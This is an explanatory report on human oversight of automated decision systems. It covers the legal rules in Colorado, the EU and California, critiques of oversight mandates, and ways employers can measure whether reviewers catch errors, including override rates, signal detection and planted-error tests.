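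All these tests depend on an employer being able to tell real authority from nominal authority. The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions that make this harder. Two are that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand over to a person when it meets others. Three are that overseers know what to do, are capable of doing it, and have the right intentions. The other seven are about how people and systems work together. Organisations assume, for example, that automation does not affect a person's judgment, that overseers have both the authority and the tools to override, and that a person can make up for a poor system.

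Another of the seven is that explanations improve oversight. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation, their choices became less accurate. The EDPS also gives an example of overseers who lacked authority. In 2020, when the pandemic had closed schools, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change the algorithm.

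### Time and staffing

Colorado has adopted one of the few rules under which it matters whether the reviewer had enough time. Its law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The law covers systems that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. To do so, a system's output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome.

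The rules that the attorney general adopted on 19 November put the burden of proof on the employer, because a rejected candidate would struggle to disprove an employer's claim that a score played no real part in a decision. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, the rules presume that a score, ranking or recommendation influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it before or during the process.

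The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided had reviewed substantial other information, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had the authority and expertise to reach their own conclusion. A decision that went against the score also counts as evidence. In one example from the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples and interviews every candidate, but also sees their scores. The presumption applies, but her employer can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. An employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the first name on a ranked list.

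The test concerning the reviewer's time seems to have been added late. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible standards for comment. One would have counted any factor with more than a trivial effect, and accepted evidence such as a judgment the reviewer recorded before seeing the score. The other would have counted only substantial factors, with evidence including the reviewer's authority and understanding of the subject. Neither list of evidence included time.

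This addition affects staffing even though the rules set no minimum. A recruiter with four hours to review 200 applications has 72 seconds for each. Her employer would find it hard to argue that she had time to weigh the work samples. It would need to give her fewer applications, hire another recruiter, or accept that the law covers its software.

If the law covers the software, the employer must give a rejected candidate an explanation within 30 days, including the part the software played. The candidate can also ask for a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days without help from AI. An employer that rebuts the presumption avoids these duties, so the candidate would have no right under this law to a second review even if a careful reviewer had made the same mistake as the software.

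Colorado's statute also excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A summary that omits a candidate's best job could hurt her as much as a low score.

Enforcement is uncertain for now. xAI, an AI company, has challenged the law, and Staney reports that a court order prevents enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The adopted rules were also not yet final in early December. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, employers get 60 days to fix a violation, and the law gives candidates no new right to sue.

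The EU's AI Act sets a staffing requirement for one task. Two competent people must separately verify a match from a high-risk biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it. Mishcon de Reya notes an exemption for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where the law considers this disproportionate. The rule resembles minimum crew requirements in aviation and nuclear power, but it doesn't limit how many matches the two people handle in an hour. For other systems, Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

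A separate EU law, the Platform Work Directive, goes further for companies that manage couriers, drivers and other workers through an app. It requires them to have "sufficient human resources" to oversee automated decisions about those workers. The directive doesn't define "sufficient", so regulators and courts will have to decide how many overseers a platform needs. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

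### Protection for people who intervene

The European Data Protection Supervisor states that overseers can exercise real control only if they do not fear implicit or explicit consequences for overriding the system. Few binding rules protect them from such consequences. One exception is the EU's Platform Work Directive, which protects platforms' overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. It would not cover a pharmacist or a clerk in a Polish job centre. In the United States, the Right to Override Act would protect health professionals, but Congress has not passed it.

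Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to have the "necessary authority", which an overseer whose manager punishes overrides arguably lacks. No court has considered this argument because the duty does not apply yet. The Act also extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, but a nurse who holds a treatment is not reporting a breach.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, has a similar gap. It applies to developers of the most powerful AI models and protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the Act, or what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious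 injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The Act does not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, which features in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals, though other employment laws may protect staff who talk to one. The Act protects reporting a danger but not acting on it, so an engineer who halts a training run on a suspicion would need some other protection.

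The table shows which of the four factors each set of rules covers. For the GDPR and the Colorado and California privacy rules, the entries are mostly tests of whether a person really made the decision, rather than duties that apply to every employer.

| Rules | Culture | Training | Procedures | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Protection for reporting breaches | Competent, trained overseers | Power to override and stop | Two people for biometric matches |
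| GDPR | None | Competent reviewer | Authority to change the decision | None |
| EDPS paper (guidance) | No fear of consequences | Examples of failures | Usable means of overriding | Enough time for review |
| Platform Work Directive | No punishment for oversight work | Competent, trained overseers | Authority to override | "Sufficient" staff |
| Colorado | None | Expertise in the subject | Authority to decide independently | Reasonable time |
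| California privacy rules | None | Ability to interpret the output | Authority to change the decision | None |
| Medicare Advantage | None | Expertise in the relevant field | Review of the individual's circumstances | None |
| California frontier AI law | Protection for reporting dangers | None | Anonymous reporting channel at the largest developers | None |

### Green's case against oversight requirements

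Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks such rules can do harm even when organisations follow them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. Requiring it can then make a bad system look acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say. When the system does harm, that person is also easy to blame, while the officials who bought it and the company that built it escape attention.

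The Polish job centres fit this description well, since clerks had the final say in name but often not in practice.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then review both, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval. Under this proposal, the Polish ministry would have had to test, before introducing its program, whether clerks with ordinary caseloads corrected wrong categories.

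Oversight sometimes works, as it did when child-welfare staff received faulty risk scores, but this doesn't undermine Green's proposal, because an agency with such evidence could present it. A stronger objection is that agencies may be unable to prove that oversight works for rare or unforeseen failures, and that officials working without an algorithm never have to pass a similar test. The bail judges mostly did worse than the algorithm they overrode, so a rule that blocked every system without proven oversight could leave some people with worse decisions.

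Error rates may also be too narrow a measure. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person can serve other purposes, such as giving reasons for a decision or respecting the dignity of the person it affects. Someone losing a benefit may reasonably want to speak to a human even if this doesn't make the decision more accurate. But an agency that employs people for this purpose should not also count them as a safeguard against errors.

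In a 2023 proposal summarised by the EDPS, Johann Laux keeps human overseers but designs the institution on the assumption that they may fail or have bad incentives. Organisations would justify each system in a detailed report, rotate people through supervisory roles, involve several people in decisions, and publish the results of oversight tests. People affected could challenge the outcome in court. Like Green, Laux demands evidence, but he would not make every system wait for democratic approval.

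The AI Act requires less than either proposal. Article 27 will require public bodies and some private deployers to describe their oversight measures before they start using certain high-risk systems, but they won't have to show that their overseers catch errors.

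## How can an organisation tell whether its overseers would catch a failure?

A deployer can describe its oversight in full without knowing whether anyone would notice a wrong output. The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, because software can count overrides automatically, but on its own it is weak evidence of whether overseers would catch a failure.

### What the override rate leaves out

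Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong. An overseer catches 60% of the wrong ones, which is 12, and mistakenly overrides 3% of the 980 right ones, which is about 29. She overrides about 41 outputs in total, a rate of 4.1%. A colleague who overrides 41 outputs at random has the same rate but catches about one error.

If the organisation had an expert recheck both overseers' overrides, the difference would be obvious, since 12 of hers were right and only one of her colleague's was. But this wouldn't reveal the eight errors she missed, which are among the 959 outputs she accepted. If the expert rechecked a random 100 of those, there would be a more than 40% chance of finding no errors in the sample.

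The override rate also doesn't show whether the overrides help. The system alone would have left 20 mistakes, but the better overseer's changes raise the total to 37. As in the field studies of override quality, her work is worthwhile only if a missed error does enough harm compared with a needless override. Here it would have to do about 2.5 times as much.

In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Constant agreement justifies a closer look, but like the Polish clerks' low override rate, it doesn't prove carelessness. A careless reviewer can also avoid being flagged by changing a few outputs at random.

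### Ability and readiness

The override rate depends on both sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias, which is how readily she reports an error, given the evidence she perceives. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study oversight.

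Let H be the overseer's catch rate and F the share of right outputs that she changes. The usual measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 3% becomes −1.88. A higher d′ means that she distinguishes right from wrong better, and zero means that she is guessing. A higher c means that she needs more evidence before she intervenes. The table applies the formulas to the same 1,000 outputs.

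| Overseer | Errors caught, of 20 | Right outputs changed, of 980 | Override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer in the example | 12 | 29 | 4.1% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Equally able but more reluctant | 7 | 5 | 1.2% | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Equally able but readier to act | 16 | 98 | 11.4% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| More able and equally ready | 15 | 10 | 2.5% | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Changes outputs at random | 1 | 40 | 4.1% | 0 | 1.7 |

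The more able overseer catches more errors than the one in the example but overrides the automation less often. A manager who looked only at her override rate might see it fall after a good training course and conclude that she had stopped paying attention.

Practice with failures, access to the underlying records and enough time for each case should mainly raise sensitivity, while blame, rewards and the effort of overriding should mainly change readiness. Beck and colleagues' experiment fits this: people who had to type the correct figure changed fewer of both the right and the wrong figures. Puppart and Aru's short lesson on ChatGPT seems to have made students readier to reject answers without clearly raising their sensitivity.

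The blame model from earlier can show how far a workplace shifts readiness. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection to people checking AI-assisted work, gives a formula for the best threshold. In the terms of the blame model, where k is the effort of overriding, a the blame for a needless override and m the blame for a missed error, an overseer who considers only her own costs will intervene when

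strength of evidence > (right outputs / wrong outputs) × (k + a) / (m − k)

The strength of evidence is how many times as common a warning sign is among wrong outputs as among right ones. With 980 right outputs and 20 wrong ones, the first fraction is 49. At the one-click hospital (k = 0, a = 1, m = 9), the pharmacist overrides if a sign is at least about 5.4 times as common among wrong doses as among right ones. At Ruth's hospital (k = 1, a = 6, m = 2), the sign has to be at least 343 times as common before she overrides. Very few signs are that reliable, so training Ruth to notice more of them would achieve little until the hospital changed what happens to people who override.

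Software can also change readiness. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a theme was present. Some got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others worked alone. Accuracy was about the same in every group, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present, so they made a different mix of mistakes. People who knew more about the subject were better at telling whether the theme was there, but they needed no more or less evidence than others before saying so. These were word puzzles with nothing at stake. Still, an employer that measured only accuracy would have missed the change, and hiring more knowledgeable staff might not have reversed it.

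### Fake guns in real luggage

An employer can measure its overseers' catch rate only if it knows which outputs are wrong, and the surest way to know is to plant the errors itself. Airports have long done this with threat image projection, software that occasionally inserts a pre-recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the security officer spots the weapon and gives the officer feedback.

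Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that officers at one European airport caught 88% of planted threats. At many airports under EU rules, officers whose detection rate falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening.

The evidence that planting threats improves detection is mostly indirect. People miss rare targets more often than common ones because they become less ready to report anything, and planted threats make targets less rare. Planted threats also give officers feedback, which can improve motivation and would otherwise be scarce because real bombs almost never appear. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite research for both points but did not compare officers who were shown planted threats with officers who weren't. If planted threats work by making officers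 more ready to report, officers will probably also open more harmless bags. A hit rate doesn't count these false alarms, so an officer who flagged every bag would score 100%.

The planted images also have to be realistic. When 51 officers rated 600 of them, they judged about a third unrealistic, for example because a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would leave it. They judged 65% of images unrealistic when the threat was among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag. Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so the 88% likely overstates how many real threats officers would find. Worse, officers could learn to look for signs of editing rather than for weapons.

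The scores still seem useful for comparing officers, because those who do better on planted threats also do better on a separate certification test. Airports could make the images more realistic by putting more of the threats inside bags. But Riz à Porta and colleagues advise against putting all of them there, since officers might then stop looking carefully at the trays.

Planted errors can work in other jobs too. The ICO's *Human review*, a guide to auditing AI systems, suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers are given deliberately misleading information. Under the guide, organisations should also log overrides with reasons and set target accuracy rates and sample sizes for their tests. A hospital that planted a wrong dose would need a second barrier to stop it reaching a patient if the pharmacist missed it. The risk is lower at an airport because the planted gun is only an image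 on the screen.

### Wrong marks and biased recommendations

In two recent experiments, researchers planted errors that participants believed came from an AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers could see which of the five answers were correct. Half of them reviewed an exercise with four correct answers, which should have earned an 8, and the rest reviewed one with a single correct answer, which should have earned a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

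A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have been three points from the fair mark. When the original mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.58 if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for the teachers' subjects, regions and other characteristics, the estimated difference was 0.30 points, or 22% (plausible range 0.10 to 0.50 points). When the original mark was too generous, it made no clear difference whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI.

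The mark teachers were shown influenced them more than its label did. Even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake, and had the correct answers in front of them, their own marks were out by well over a point on average. An employer that planted errors only in AI outputs might blame this on automation bias, when much of it is a general reluctance to depart from a mark somebody has already given. Planting the same errors under both labels separates the two effects. The errors also have to include both marks that are too high and marks that are too low, because a test that used only generous marks would have missed the effect of the AI label.

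Each teacher reviewed only one exercise, in return for a small donation to charity, and no real student's grade was at stake. Some teachers may have had their own reasons for giving partial credit. Younger teachers and those more confident with technology seemed more inclined to leave the AI's harsh marks unchanged, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

Researchers at the University of Washington planted racial bias instead of wrong answers. They had earlier tested three language models on real CVs, changing only the names. Norton (2026) reports in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* that the models preferred white men's names to Black men's in all 27 comparisons. Employers often rely on people to correct such bias. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which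 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether that review would help. They gave 528 online participants four minutes to choose three of five job candidates for interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Without an AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose white and other candidates at similar rates. When the AI recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs, about 90% of participants' choices favoured white candidates, and when it recommended only the others, about 9% did. When the AI had a milder bias, based on what the researchers had measured in real models, participants' choices matched that bias almost exactly.

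A manager could not have pointed to a mistake in any single decision in this experiment, because the candidates were equally qualified and following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. The unfairness appears only across many decisions. Langer and colleagues note that anyone measuring how well overseers detect unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness. In hiring, this might mean comparing how often reviewers select equally qualified candidates from each group.

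The experiment also shows how much a test's result depends on which candidates the employer plants. Participants picked the unqualified candidate in only 15% of trials, which the researchers excluded. An employer that planted only unqualified candidates would have seen its recruiters reject 85% of them, and might have concluded that its human review worked.

The university reports that taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand reduced bias by 13%, but none of the individual comparisons in the paper was statistically significant, so an employer shouldn't rely on the test.

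### How many planted errors are enough?

If an overseer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her measured catch rate is 60%, but chance alone makes this uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. A colleague who caught 35 may be no better. To reduce the uncertainty to five points either way, the employer would need about 370 planted errors.

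Testing overseers with planted errors takes time. If an overseer checks 300 outputs a shift and one in 100 contains a planted error, she will see 50 of them in about 17 shifts and 370 in about 123. By then the software may have changed. Planting errors more often would give a faster answer, but the overseer may become more alert than usual because errors are more common. If the system makes one real mistake in 1,000 outputs, adding ten planted ones makes errors eleven times as common.

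An overseer can also get a high score by luck when only a few errors are planted. One who catches all ten might have a true catch rate of only 75%, since at that rate she would still catch all ten about once in 18 tests. The formula for d′ also doesn't work for a perfect score, because z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding a half to the number caught and one to the number planted, which turns ten out of ten into 95%.

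For most employers, measuring a team makes more sense than ranking its members. Ten overseers who each review 37 planted errors would give the employer 370 to measure from. The result would be somewhat less precise than that number suggests, because the overseers differ in ability and may all miss the same kind of error. But it could still show that a hospital's evening shift catches far fewer errors than its morning shift, which would be a reason to look at staffing before blaming anyone.

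### Other measures, and how people game them

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. An organisation can test error detection by planting errors, but it needs a drill to test whether overseers can take over.

In a stop drill, the employer simulates a fault and measures how long staff take to decide to stop the system and how long the system then takes to stop. A drill at Knight Capital could have shown that nobody knew when to disconnect the router. Drills are safest on a copy of the system, with occasional drills on the real one when an interruption would do little harm.

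Review time is easy to record, but it can show only that someone did not check, as when Cigna's reviewers spent 1.2 seconds per claim. A long review is much weaker evidence that someone checked well. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who simply received one, but they were no more accurate.

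Near-miss reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant. If a caseworker reports that the software confused two claimants with the same name, the employer can add that mistake to its next set of planted errors. The employer can't calculate a catch rate from these reports, though, because staff can't report errors they didn't notice.

An employer can use a confidential survey to ask whether people are afraid to override the system. Questions about specific events are likely to be more useful than questions about trust, because participants in the hiring experiment who said the AI's recommendations were poor still followed them in some conditions. The employer could ask, "In the past month, did you accept an output that you thought was wrong, and why?"

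All these measures become less reliable once somebody's pay or job depends on them.

| Measure | How people could game it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Change outputs at random, or fix errors without recording an override | Recheck samples of both overridden and accepted outputs |
| Catch rate on planted errors | Warn colleagues, learn to recognise the planted errors, or flag everything; managers could plant easy ones | Vary the errors, have an outsider choose them, and count needless overrides |
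| Review time | Leave a case open while doing something else | Use it only to find reviews that were impossibly short |
| Near-miss reports | Report trivial events to reach a target, or stay silent to keep the number low | Set no target, and compare reports with the system's logs |
| Stop drills | Announce the date, or choose a quiet hour and the best team | Pick the time at random from all shifts, including nights |
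| Surveys | Managers press staff for good answers, or work out who said what in a small team | Have an outside body run the survey and report only on large groups |

Even a good catch rate doesn't show why overseers miss errors. To find out, Ruth's hospital could plant ten orders that give a child's weight in the wrong units, and add a "looks odd" button for pharmacists. Pressing it would not affect the order, and Ruth's manager would not see that she had pressed it. If Ruth pressed it for eight of the ten orders but overrode only three, she could recognise the errors, and the hospital should check whether its override form or her manager is discouraging her from acting on them. If she pressed it for only three, she would need better training or more time.
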